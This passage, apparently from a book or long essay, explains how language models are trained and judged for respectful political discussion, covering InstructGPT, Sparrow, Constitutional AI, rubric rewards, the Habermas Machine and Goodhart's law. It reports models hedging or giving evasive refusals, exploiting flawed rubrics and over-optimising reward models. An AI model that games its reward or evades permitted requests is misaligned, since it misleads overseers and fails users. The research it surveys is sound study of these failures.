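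The 85% figure depends on what the contractors took "better" to mean. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American, and three quarters were under 35. OpenAI had selected its training contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and which answers were best. People who had produced no training data and hadn't been screened this way liked InstructGPT about as much, which is decent evidence that the model hadn't just learned the habits of 40 people.

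The training contractors agreed about 73% of the time. If chance alone would give 50% agreement, that is a kappa of about 0.45, far below the 0.9 that Ana and Ben reached by looking for rude words. Most comparisons had only one rater, so the data usually couldn't show where people disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues note that following the average rater may be wrong when a text mainly affects a minority group, whose preferences could deserve more weight.

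The instructions to contractors also shaped the result. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training but truth and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so "better" referred to a different construct in each. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows, and they suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

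Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the preferences of their contractors, who followed the researchers' instructions and worked on requests that came mostly from OpenAI's customers. They don't claim that these were the right people to ask.

### Rules, one at a time

Early in the project, OpenAI asked its contractors whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how somebody might use the text. OpenAI replaced it with more specific questions, such as whether the output insulted a protected group. DeepMind took this approach much further by training a chatbot called Sparrow on 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*).

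Raters picked the best of several replies. In a separate task, they saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and then judged whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model on the preferences and another on the rule judgements. The rule model takes a conversation and a rule as input and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule.

Somebody then has to combine the scores. In training, the reward was mainly the preference score plus the average of the rule scores, after rescaling. For choosing between several finished replies, Glaese and colleagues used a product:

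score = preference × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where preference lies between 0 and 1, and p₁ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule 1. Suppose a reply certainly follows 22 of the rules and almost certainly breaks the last one, with a p of 0.01. The ordinary average of its rule scores is 0.96, so the breach hardly shows. The bracket in the formula gives 0.82, which is a heavier penalty. Even so, a reply that people like enough can beat a reply that breaks nothing. These "rules" are terms in a sum or a product, not prohibitions.

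People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Sparrow improved on most rules but not on those about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. The researchers had collected less data on these rules, partly to spare raters from distressing material. They also suspect that raters who were only choosing the best reply may have rewarded some replies that broke the rules, since many of them had never seen the rule task.

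### Do specific rules help the raters?

Glaese and colleagues tested whether splitting a vague rule into specific ones makes judgements more reliable. They had two people rate each of 1,078 conversations with an early version of the chatbot against the specific rules about harm and against one general rule banning statements "that could be considered harmful". They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

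| | General rule | Specific rules, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (alpha) | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Chance that a reward model ranks a bad conversation as worse than a good one | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The second row compares two reward models trained on the same ratings. One learned only whether a conversation broke any rule, while the other also learned which rule. So specific rules helped both the people and the model. For an engineer, this suggests asking "Does the answer state the other side's main reason?" rather than "Is this good for public debate?" But 0.53 is only moderate agreement, and it came from short rules that the researchers designed to be easy to apply.

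A list of specific rules also has gaps. Among 566 conversations in which people tried to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 contained a type of harm that no specific rule covered. Glaese and colleagues suggest also keeping a general rule to find new specific ones.

Judging one conversation at a time can't reveal a pattern across many. A model can obey a rule against stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. It could also describe both sides of the street dispute fairly each time but always give the cyclists the last word. On a test with ambiguous questions about social groups, training doubled Sparrow's average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the stereotype and −1 means never choosing it.

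### Letting a model apply the principles

Sparrow still needed people to judge whether each rule had been broken. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had people judge helpfulness and a language model judge harm. The model used about ten written principles, which they called a constitution.

The method has two stages. In the first, the researchers send a harmful request, such as one for help with getting into a neighbour's wifi, to a model they have trained only to be helpful. The model usually complies. They then instruct it to criticise its answer according to a principle and rewrite it accordingly. They can repeat this several times, drawing a principle at random for each round, and they fine-tune a model on the final versions. These versions are demonstrations, as in PALMS, except that a model wrote them.

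In the second stage, the model from the first stage produces two answers to each harmful request, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices, together with human comparisons for helpfulness, train a reward model. The remaining steps are much the same as for InstructGPT.

A list of ten principles is appealing partly because people can read it. If a company published tens of thousands of human labels, outsiders would still learn little about its aims, because nobody can take in the labels' combined effect. A developer who changes its mind can also edit a principle without collecting new labels. Bai and colleagues argue that developers of a general AI system can't avoid choosing principles for it, but can decide whether to state them.

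Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human judgements of harm. In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and models had learned to evade. The crowdworkers who judged the new models were instead told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better definition of a good refusal, rather than from replacing the people who applied it.

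A short principle also leaves a lot for the model to interpret. One instruction was to find ways in which its answer was "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal", with none of these words defined. The courtesy team and the reasons team could both agree to a principle favoring the more respectful answer, and the model would then decide which team's view to apply. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research and that a wider group should redo them. Later projects have asked members of the public to draft a constitution.

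OpenAI and Anthropic have since published much longer documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic has kept the word "constitution". Outsiders can use these documents to dispute a company's idea of a balanced answer about politics. But they can't tell from the documents how often a model gives such an answer, because that also depends on the training examples, the judge and how the company combines the scores.

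### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric turns the principles into a checklist with points. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt comes with its own criteria, a judge decides whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = Σ(weight × verdict) / Σ(weight)

where a verdict is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. The method suits questions that have no single correct answer for a program to check, in medicine for example, and most questions about public life are like that.

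Suppose the engineer's rubric for questions about the street has three criteria. An answer should describe the opposing view fairly (weight 3), offer evidence (weight 2) and be civil (weight 1). A resident asks the model to argue for keeping the street closed, and the model writes two answers.

Answer X reads, "Keep it closed. The people who want it reopened have a serious worry, which is that some patients can't walk to the clinic from the new parking bays. But the councillors dithering over this are cowards."

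Answer Y reads, "Thank you for asking. According to the council's survey, four in five shoppers come on foot, so the closure is unlikely to hurt trade. Opponents just want to park outside the shops."

| Criterion | Weight | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair account of the opposing view | 3 | Yes | No |
| Evidence | 2 | No | Yes |
| Civility | 1 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| Reward if civility has weight 2 | | 3/7 | 4/7 |

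The answers tie. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has a model write several answers to the same prompt and pushes it towards those that score above the group's average. If X and Y are the whole group, neither is above average and the model learns nothing from them. If the engineer raises the weight on civility from 1 to 2, which may take her a few seconds, Y scores higher. On every prompt with the same trade-off, training will then push the model towards polite answers that misdescribe the other side.

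### Ways around the weights

*Rubrics as Rewards* also tests giving the judge the whole rubric, with each criterion labeled by importance, and asking for one overall score. The engineer no longer has to tune numerical weights. But the trade-offs between criteria are then left to the judge, and nobody can look up how much weight it gives to civility, for example.

A veto prevents some trade-offs. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, gives an answer partial credit for most criteria, but certain failures cancel both that credit and the credit for a correct final answer. If the engineer made misrepresenting the other side such a failure, Y would get no credit and X would win, however much weight civility had. A veto suits a criterion she would not trade for anything, but a judge that wrongly detects a misrepresentation would cancel all credit for an otherwise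 good answer.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that adding up points gives the same reward to different patterns of verdicts, as happened to X and Y. They borrow a statistical model of the kind that examiners use to work out a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers. In its usual form it is

P(answer meets criterion j) = σ(aⱼ × (q − bⱼ))

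where q is the quality of the answer, bⱼ is how hard the criterion is to meet, and aⱼ is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The reward then depends on what the whole pattern of verdicts implies about q. If good and bad answers are almost equally likely to be civil, civility reveals little about quality and hardly affects the score.

With a small language model, this method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO on average across four sets of rubrics, and between 2.8 and 5.6 points higher on the hardest medical and scientific criteria. But it assumes that all the criteria measure a single underlying quality, so that a better answer is more likely to meet each of them. That is reasonable for medical answers, which can be more or less correct, but doubtful for public debate. In the House of Commons debates that Steenbergen and colleagues coded, respect for other people's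 demands tended to fall as the other scores rose. The statistical model also estimates how informative civility is, whereas the engineer's weight was meant to express how much civility matters.

### What do models learn from rubrics?

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment in rubric training. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on most of a set of 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had selected or written. One of Google's Gemini models judged whether its responses met the criteria, at a total cost of about $12. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, and then declined.

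Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. The engineer's model could probably learn civility quickly, because it involves adding some phrases and avoiding others, but a fair account of the opposing view requires knowing what the opponents think. If the total score rises, she should check which criteria account for the rise, because a rubric she wrote for the reasons team may produce a model that mainly pleases the courtesy team.

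This result comes from one run on one small model. The researchers picked the best of ten saved versions by its score on the test prompts, which slightly inflates the result. The decline after the third pass could have several causes. One known risk is that models learn to exploit flaws in a rubric, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes as overfitting to brittle criteria.

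### How reliable is a model judge?

Rubric training depends on a model's verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) says that concrete criteria make a model judge less biased and more consistent from one run to the next. Sparrow's results make this plausible, since human raters and reward models both did better with specific rules. In 2022, Bai and colleagues found that larger language models were better at picking the more helpful, honest and harmless of two answers, especially if they reasoned step by step first, and today's judges are far more capable than those models.

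A total built from several small decisions can still be unreliable. Suppose a judge is right about each criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent. It would get all three verdicts on an answer right 73% of the time, and all seven on a longer rubric 48% of the time. It would correctly score X and Y as tied in only about 54% of attempts, and would score one above the other in the rest. Both answers would still average 3 out of 6 over many attempts, so errors of this kind slow training more than they misdirect it.

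Errors that always go in the same direction are worse. A judge might, for example, credit an answer with describing the opposing view fairly whenever it contains the words "critics argue". Like Ana and Ben with their guide, the judge could be consistent and still wrong, and the model would learn to write "critics argue" before a caricature. To catch this, the engineer would need people from both sides of the dispute to read a sample of answers and say whether their own view was described fairly.

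A model can rate a criterion inaccurately even when it is given a detailed written definition, as GPT-4 did with undemocratic practices in the experiments on political feeds. Newer models would probably do better, but a developer has to check this for each criterion, because a model can score well overall and still get one criterion badly wrong.

### Where the vagueness goes

All four methods keep the vagueness of "respectful disagreement", but each puts it in a different place, which affects who can find it and argue about it.

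| Method | Where the vagueness goes | What a critic can challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations (PALMS) | Into the examples | Particular answers, and the positions behind them |
| Comparisons (InstructGPT) | Into the raters | Who they were and what instructions they had |
| Written rules (Sparrow, Constitutional AI) | Into the rules, and how people or a model read them | The wording and the way a judge applied it |
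| Rubrics | Into the weights, as well as the criteria | The list, each verdict and each number |

Examples can convey qualities that are hard to describe, such as tone, but readers have to guess what the examples have in common. If none of the 80 answers mentions cowards, nobody can tell whether the angry post about the clinic would have been acceptable. OpenAI also kept the 70 broad questions and answers private, so outsiders could read the positions but not most of the training text.

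Comparisons don't require a definition, which is their main attraction when people can recognise a good answer on sight. This is a drawback in a political dispute. If 60 of 100 raters support the street closure, their choices may favour answers that support it, and the reward model will pass that preference on even though nobody wrote it down. Rules and rubrics are written down, so the other 40 raters can object to them.

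Developers mix these methods. InstructGPT began with demonstrations and then used comparisons, Sparrow combined rules with preferences, and training with a rubric usually requires a model already trained on comparisons. A system with a clear public rubric can therefore still reflect the tastes of contractors whose identities only the company knows.

The engineer chose the weights 3, 2 and 1 rather than deriving them from a measurement, even though rubrics look like the most exact method. Before training, she could score a few hundred answers under several sets of weights that her colleagues consider reasonable. The exact weights don't matter where the same answer scores highest under every set. If the top answer changes, as it does with X and Y, she has found a disagreement about what respect requires, and she could show both answers to the residents instead of settling it herself through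 her choice of weights.

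## Can a model be trained to improve discussion itself?

Whether a text helps the residents discuss the street depends on how they react to it, but a judge can apply the engineer's rubric to an answer without consulting them. Some researchers have therefore made these reactions the target in systems that write a statement for a divided group or help opponents phrase their messages to each other.

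### Writing for a group

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a language model with 70 billion parameters to write statements that people with different opinions could all accept. British participants in small groups each wrote a short opinion on a question about British politics, such as whether to lower speed limits. The model used these opinions to draft statements, which the group members rated from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality.

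The researchers fine-tuned the writing model on the statements with high quality ratings. They used the agreement ratings to train a reward model that uses a person's own opinion to predict how much that person would agree with a statement. InstructGPT's reward model, by contrast, gives an answer the same score for every reader.

For a new question, the writing model drafts 16 statements, and the reward model predicts how much each group member would approve of each one. A formula combines these predictions into one score per draft, and the group sees the draft with the highest score. Bakker and colleagues used predicted approval to choose between finished drafts, but didn't train the writing model to maximise it directly.

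### Average approval or the unhappiest member?

Economists call such a formula a social welfare function. With n members whose predicted approvals are u₁ to uₙ, Bakker and colleagues use

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

where α sets how much the formula dislikes inequality. At α = 0, W is the plain average. As α rises, low scores matter more, and in the limit W is the score of the least satisfied member. (At α = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, so the nth root of the product of the scores takes its place.)

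Suppose Alice and Carol want the closed street reopened and Bob, a cyclist, doesn't. The model drafts two statements, "Reopen the street to all cars" and "Keep the street closed, but give permits to disabled patients and their drivers". The table shows the predicted approvals.

| | Reopen | Permits |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 7 | 5 |
| Carol | 7 | 4 |
| Bob | 1 | 5 |
| Average (α = 0) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
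| α = 1 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Least satisfied member (α = ∞) | 1 | 4 |

From the same predictions, the average favours reopening the street and the worst-off rule favours the permits. If the engineer built such a system, by choosing α she would be deciding how much two people's strong approval can outweigh one person's strong objection.

Bakker and colleagues tested several welfare functions and found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the lowest one, so the choice mattered less in practice than the example suggests. The most dissenting member already rated statements chosen for average approval above the alternatives. The functions may have performed similarly because a model trained on well-rated group statements seldom drafts anything as one-sided as "Reopen the street to all cars", so changing the function would rarely change which statement is selected.

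### Did the statements fit the group?

Participants preferred the trained model's statements to those of prompted models more than 70% of the time. They also preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another member 65% of the time, but this comparison favors the model because members were giving their own views rather than seeking agreement. On questions that had divided a group, 41% of rounds produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with.

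A model could get high ratings by writing pleasant statements that anyone would accept. To check for this, the researchers sometimes secretly left out one or two members' opinions. The excluded members' agreement with the resulting statements was about half a point lower than the others' on the seven-point scale, but they rated the quality about the same. This is good evidence of discriminant validity, since the agreement score measured more than good prose. However, the difference is fairly small, which suggests that much of the statements' appeal was general.

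### The Habermas Machine

DeepMind's next system added a round of criticism and a vote. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it the Habermas Machine and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. A group typically had five members, and each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person writes an opinion in private, along with reasons for it.
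2. The machine drafts group statements and predicts how each member would rank them. Members then rank a selection of statements themselves.
3. The machine returns the winning statement, and each member writes a private criticism of it.
4. The machine uses the criticisms to write new versions. Members rank these, then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The machine combines rankings instead of scores. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), in which the machine's designers discuss its prospects and answer critics, explains that adding up scores assumes one person's 7 means the same as another's and may reward people who exaggerate. The voting rule prevents nearly identical statements from splitting the vote, as similar candidates might in an election.

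But rankings don't record how strongly people feel. In the street example, Alice and Carol both rank reopening above the permits, so they outvote Bob two to one. His score of 1 counts no more than a mild preference would. Bob's best chance of being heard is in the round of criticism.

The experiments suggest that this round helps people like Bob. Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. These positions correlated at 0.64 with people's own ratings of the proposal, which is some outside evidence for the embedding measure. Members preferred the revised statement about two thirds of the time. They also ranked revisions that used their criticisms above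 revisions by a machine that hadn't seen the criticisms, so they weren't just favoring the later text.

### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised them a generous bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

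The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated them clearer, more informative and less like one person's opinion. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Tessler and colleagues' abstract describes the statements as more "unbiased", which fits the finding about one person's opinion better than the findings about fairness.

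The mediators in the experiment were amateurs with a little training who only wrote statements and had no round of criticism. The machine's 12-point lead over them isn't evidence that it can replace a professional mediator, who would normally also talk to people, ask questions and notice when somebody is upset. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine took seconds and the mediators took several minutes.

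### Did the groups become less divided?

The researchers measured division with a simple index:

group agreement = |% who agree − % who disagree|

A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60, so one person joining the larger side adds 40 points. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average, which is equivalent to roughly one such change in every five discussions. In one of the three main samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

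People might have moved towards agreement simply because they had read other opinions. To test this, a further 372 participants read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement didn't change. This is good evidence for the mediated procedure, but not necessarily for using a machine as the mediator. Tessler and colleagues found a similar movement towards agreement in the rounds that human mediators had won, so a good statement by a person may work just as well.

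The majority side grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, while the minority side grew in 20 to 26%. Whether this shift toward the majority is an improvement depends on whether the majority was right, and the machine doesn't check facts.

### A citizens' assembly without experts

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a harder test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that runs citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who matched the British population on characteristics such as age, ethnicity and region. These participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023 and discussed nine questions in small groups.

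Group agreement rose again. There was also some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but opinion on Brexit didn't change.

A shared shift in views could mean that the machine was steering everyone. The researchers tested whether more people came to support a proposal when the machine's statements leaned further towards it, and found no statistically significant link. That is reassuring, but the test could have missed a subtle influence, such as from which arguments the statements included. The assembly also left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that such assemblies normally include, so participants could draw only on their own knowledge and each other's.

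### Is approving a text the same as deliberating?

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine is built on a very narrow idea of deliberative democracy. He thinks it overvalues agreement, confines participation to a private space and reduces people to producing and rating opinions. Participants also didn't set the agenda, because another language model drafted the questions and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive remarks. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes a related complaint about the loss of human elements such as trust and empathy.

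Coders using Steenbergen and colleagues' codebook for parliamentary debates could judge the reasons in Bob's private opinion, but they would find no respect or disrespect for Alice's arguments, because he never answers her. The group statement might acknowledge both sides very well, but the machine wrote that acknowledgement, and Bob and Alice only approved it.

Tessler and colleagues took from Habermas the idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions, but this reading is disputed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the critic Volpe's objection that Habermas doesn't want discussion organised around reaching consensus. Habermas himself objected to the use of his name and said the researchers had misunderstood his theory, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's "Habermas Machine"* (2025), a blog post about an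 article in the Süddeutsche Zeitung. Google DeepMind responded that it didn't intend to use the name in future.

The designers reply that common ground need not mean a shared opinion. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that a statement could take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and serve as the agenda for a later debate or vote. It cites Mouffe on the value of making legitimate disagreements visible. The designers accept that private mediation loses some of the trust and empathy of a meeting, but argue that it frees people from social pressure. They add that nobody yet knows whether good proposals require that trust and empathy. In their surveys, participants often said they had learned about other views and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one.

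This reply is convincing about what such a machine could do, but the existing one selects statements by predicted approval, which does not reward an honest account of a disagreement. Suppose it drafts "Everyone should be able to reach the clinic", and Alice, Bob and Carol would each rate this 6 out of 7. This statement beats both earlier ones under every welfare function in the table. In a ranked vote, it would lose to reopening the street, which Alice and Carol each rate 7, but all three would rank it above the permits, the only real compromise. Yet the statement is too vague to settle whether cars may use the street.

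The designers recognise this danger for large groups, where they think maximising endorsement might produce short, bland statements. They propose splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in two further stages. People could inspect the result at every stage. Nobody has shown that this works, and the views of a minority spread thinly across the tables could be lost at the first stage. The designers also note that the machine relies on people stating their opinions sincerely, which they are less likely to do once a real decision depends on the outcome.

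Some people may not want a machine in this role at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 Germans about the use of AI in deliberation and concludes that certain groups can be much less willing to accept it. The respondents weren't judging actual outputs, so they might feel differently after trying such a system.

### Helping opponents talk to each other

A model can also help people word their messages to each other. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested this on arguments about gun control in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*. They prompted GPT-3 without fine-tuning it for the task. Their target was the feeling of being understood, which they wrote into the instructions instead of a reward.

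In October 2022, 1,574 Americans each chatted online with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws. In some pairs, one person regularly received three suggested rewordings of a message before sending it. One version restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that holding a different view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send a suggestion, edit it or keep the original.

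The angry post about the street might have read, "Spare me the lecture on clean air." A version with validation could read, "I can see that clean air matters to you, but my mother has missed two appointments." This keeps the demand but gives some recognition to the other person's reason. The courtesy team would like the polite versions best, while the reasons team would prefer the restatements because they at least acknowledge the rival claim.

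Afterwards, people answered questions about the quality of the conversation, such as whether they had felt heard, and about "democratic reciprocity", or willingness to respect the views of political opponents in general. Among people whose partner had received at least one set of suggestions, conversation quality was about 4 percentage points higher than in chats without the assistant, and reciprocity was 2.5 points higher. When the partner had received four or more sets, reciprocity was about 6 points higher. The people who used the assistant didn't report better conversations, but their reciprocity rose about as much as their partners' did.

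The assistant produced no additional change in participants' views on gun policy. Argyle and colleagues had predicted this and regard it as a strength, because a platform could improve a conversation without pushing people towards a position. By this standard, the Habermas Machine's eight-point shift would be a side effect to watch, but its designers count it as a success. The two teams define a good discussion differently, and a platform's operators who wanted to meet both definitions would have to decide whether changing people's minds is part of the aim.

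Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the planned length. The larger effect at four suggestions depends on assuming that the assistant didn't influence who stayed. The number of suggestions people used is also uncertain, because the paper reports 1,798 accepted suggestions but analyses "all 899" replaced messages, exactly half as many.

A more basic limit is that people can feel understood without being understood. If GPT-3 writes "I can see that clean air matters to you" and the sender clicks on it without reading the other person's message, the partner may rate the conversation highly for understanding that the sender never had. The senders' own reciprocity also rose, which suggests that at least some of them did more than click on suggestions. But a test of real understanding would be to have each person describe the other's position and let the other judge the description.

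### What lasts, and what happens on a real platform

When Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no sign that the effects had lasted. They hadn't expected one short chat to change people permanently, and think the help would have to continue. A messaging service could provide that, but people might learn to ignore the suggestions or distrust messages that sound too considerate.

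A later field experiment with chatbots, *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), had discouraging results for lasting behavior change. Researchers worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities, the biggest with 37 million members. They invited people whose comments had been removed as highly toxic to talk with a chatbot, and compared them with people who agreed to take part but had no such conversation. The researchers read 150 conversations and their assessment was generally positive, but none of the five versions of the chatbot had a statistically significant effect on how people behaved afterwards.

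The Reddit chatbot talked to people after they had misbehaved, while GPT-3 helped people during an argument, so the Reddit study isn't a replication of the gun control experiment. People who post toxic comments may also be unusually hard to influence. But in the Reddit study, a pleasant conversation with the chatbot was a poor guide to how people later behaved in their own communities, and that behavior matters more to a platform than survey answers given straight after a chat.

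One problem with training on real political arguments is that they contain the behaviour the developer wants to avoid. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Noisy Data for Political Argument Generation*, Churina and Jaidka (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on Twitter and Reddit posts that people had labelled for justification, incivility and reciprocity (here, attempts to engage others, such as genuine questions). About a fifth of the Twitter posts that offered a justification were also uncivil. After fine-tuning, the model's output contained more of most kinds of toxicity but fewer personal attacks.

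The fine-tuned model used more of the moves that make up an argument, such as agreeing, disagreeing and citing outside claims, than the model given only instructions, but far fewer than people did. The paper is less clear about overall quality. According to its abstract, models fine-tuned on Reddit posts had the highest discussion quality, but in its results table the prompted versions score much higher on respect, compassion and curiosity. All these scores come from Perspective, which has known weaknesses.

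### When the model is a participant

When a resident asks a chatbot whether the street should reopen, there is no opponent in the conversation, and the chatbot's answer becomes part of the public argument. In autumn 2025, two developers published definitions of political neutrality for such answers and tested their models against those definitions.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01%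 of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Like X's figure for healthy posts, this percentage looks better because its denominator includes nonpolitical content, such as answers about recipes and homework.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) compared models' answers to 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair set the same task from opposing political positions, such as writing an essay in favour of each party's approach to health care. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledged opposing arguments, and whether the model refused. For even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 94%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

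The two definitions can conflict. A model that eagerly supports whichever side the user takes could do well on Anthropic's main measure because it treats both sides alike, but OpenAI would mark it down for amplifying the user's view. Each developer also wrote its own definition, chose the prompts and used its own model as the grader. This doesn't make the results false, and Anthropic's test put a competitor slightly ahead. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat the test with another grader or dispute the criteria.

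Readers can judge a model's answers in place of a developer's grader. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, had more than 10,000 Americans judge political answers from 24 models. Both Democrats and Republicans tended to see a slant to the left. The study came out before the two developers' tests and covered older models, so it can't confirm or refute their scores. It also measures perceived slant, which can differ from unfairness. A resident who wrongly believes the clinic has closed may well call an answer biased for saying it is open.

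## What happens when a proxy is optimised hard?

Developers usually push their chosen measure as high as it will go, which can break its link to whatever it stands for. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

Goodhart's law doesn't explain why the link between a proxy and its goal breaks, or how much harm follows. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A health score for posts can fail in all four ways.

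### Four ways for a score to go wrong

Regressional Goodhart happens because every score is partly error, so the posts with the highest scores tend to be the ones with errors in their favour. If true quality and error are independent, both follow a bell curve and the error averages zero, then

expected true quality = average + (score − average) × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

where V is the variance, a measure of spread. Suppose the variance of quality is 3 and that of the error is 1. A post that scores 8 points above average will typically be only 6 points better than average. This will disappoint the engineer, but a higher score still means a better post. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest mechanism to beat, because she can use Bayes' theorem to discount high scores.

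The result changes if the errors are occasionally enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that when very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in quality, the items at the top of the ranking get worse as their scores rise. Suppose the engineer counts approving votes, and the count is usually off by two or three, but sometimes somebody buys 5,000 fake votes. If she picks the top ten posts out of a million, most of them will have bought votes.

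Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy worked. Among ordinary replies, one that includes an apology may well be more respectful than one that doesn't. But a model rewarded by the courtesy team could learn to write nothing but apologies, and the team's data would contain no such replies to reveal the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a real case, in which optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

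In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but the proxy doesn't cause the goal. Good threads may have long comments because the people in them know a lot about the subject. A 200-word minimum would make comments longer without making their writers more knowledgeable.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone who wants to manipulate the score, such as the coordinated raters who could suppress a Community Note. A commenter who wants to exclude people born abroad can also put "With respect" in front of the demand to try to improve its score. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) uses case studies to argue that the online environment and current business practices make such failures worse.

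### When leaving something out ends in harm

Any score an engineer writes will leave out something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when this causes harm. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only J of them (J < L). People always want more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so the machine eventually has to give up some of one to get more of another.

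Their example is a recommendation feed with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), variety of content (C) and community well-being (D). The total value is

U = A + B + C + D

and users' limited attention imposes the constraint

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Because of the squares, each extra point of an attribute uses more attention than the last. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the feed starts with A and B at 1 and C and D at 7, so U is 16. Well-being is hard to measure, so the designers tell the machine to maximise A + B.

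At first everyone gains, and U reaches its highest possible value, 20, when all four attributes reach 5. But A + B is only 10 at that point, and the machine can raise it to 14.1 by letting variety and well-being fall to zero. U then falls to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

In this example the loss is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it has no limit, in the sense that the machine will eventually reach an outcome as bad as any you care to name, under two conditions:

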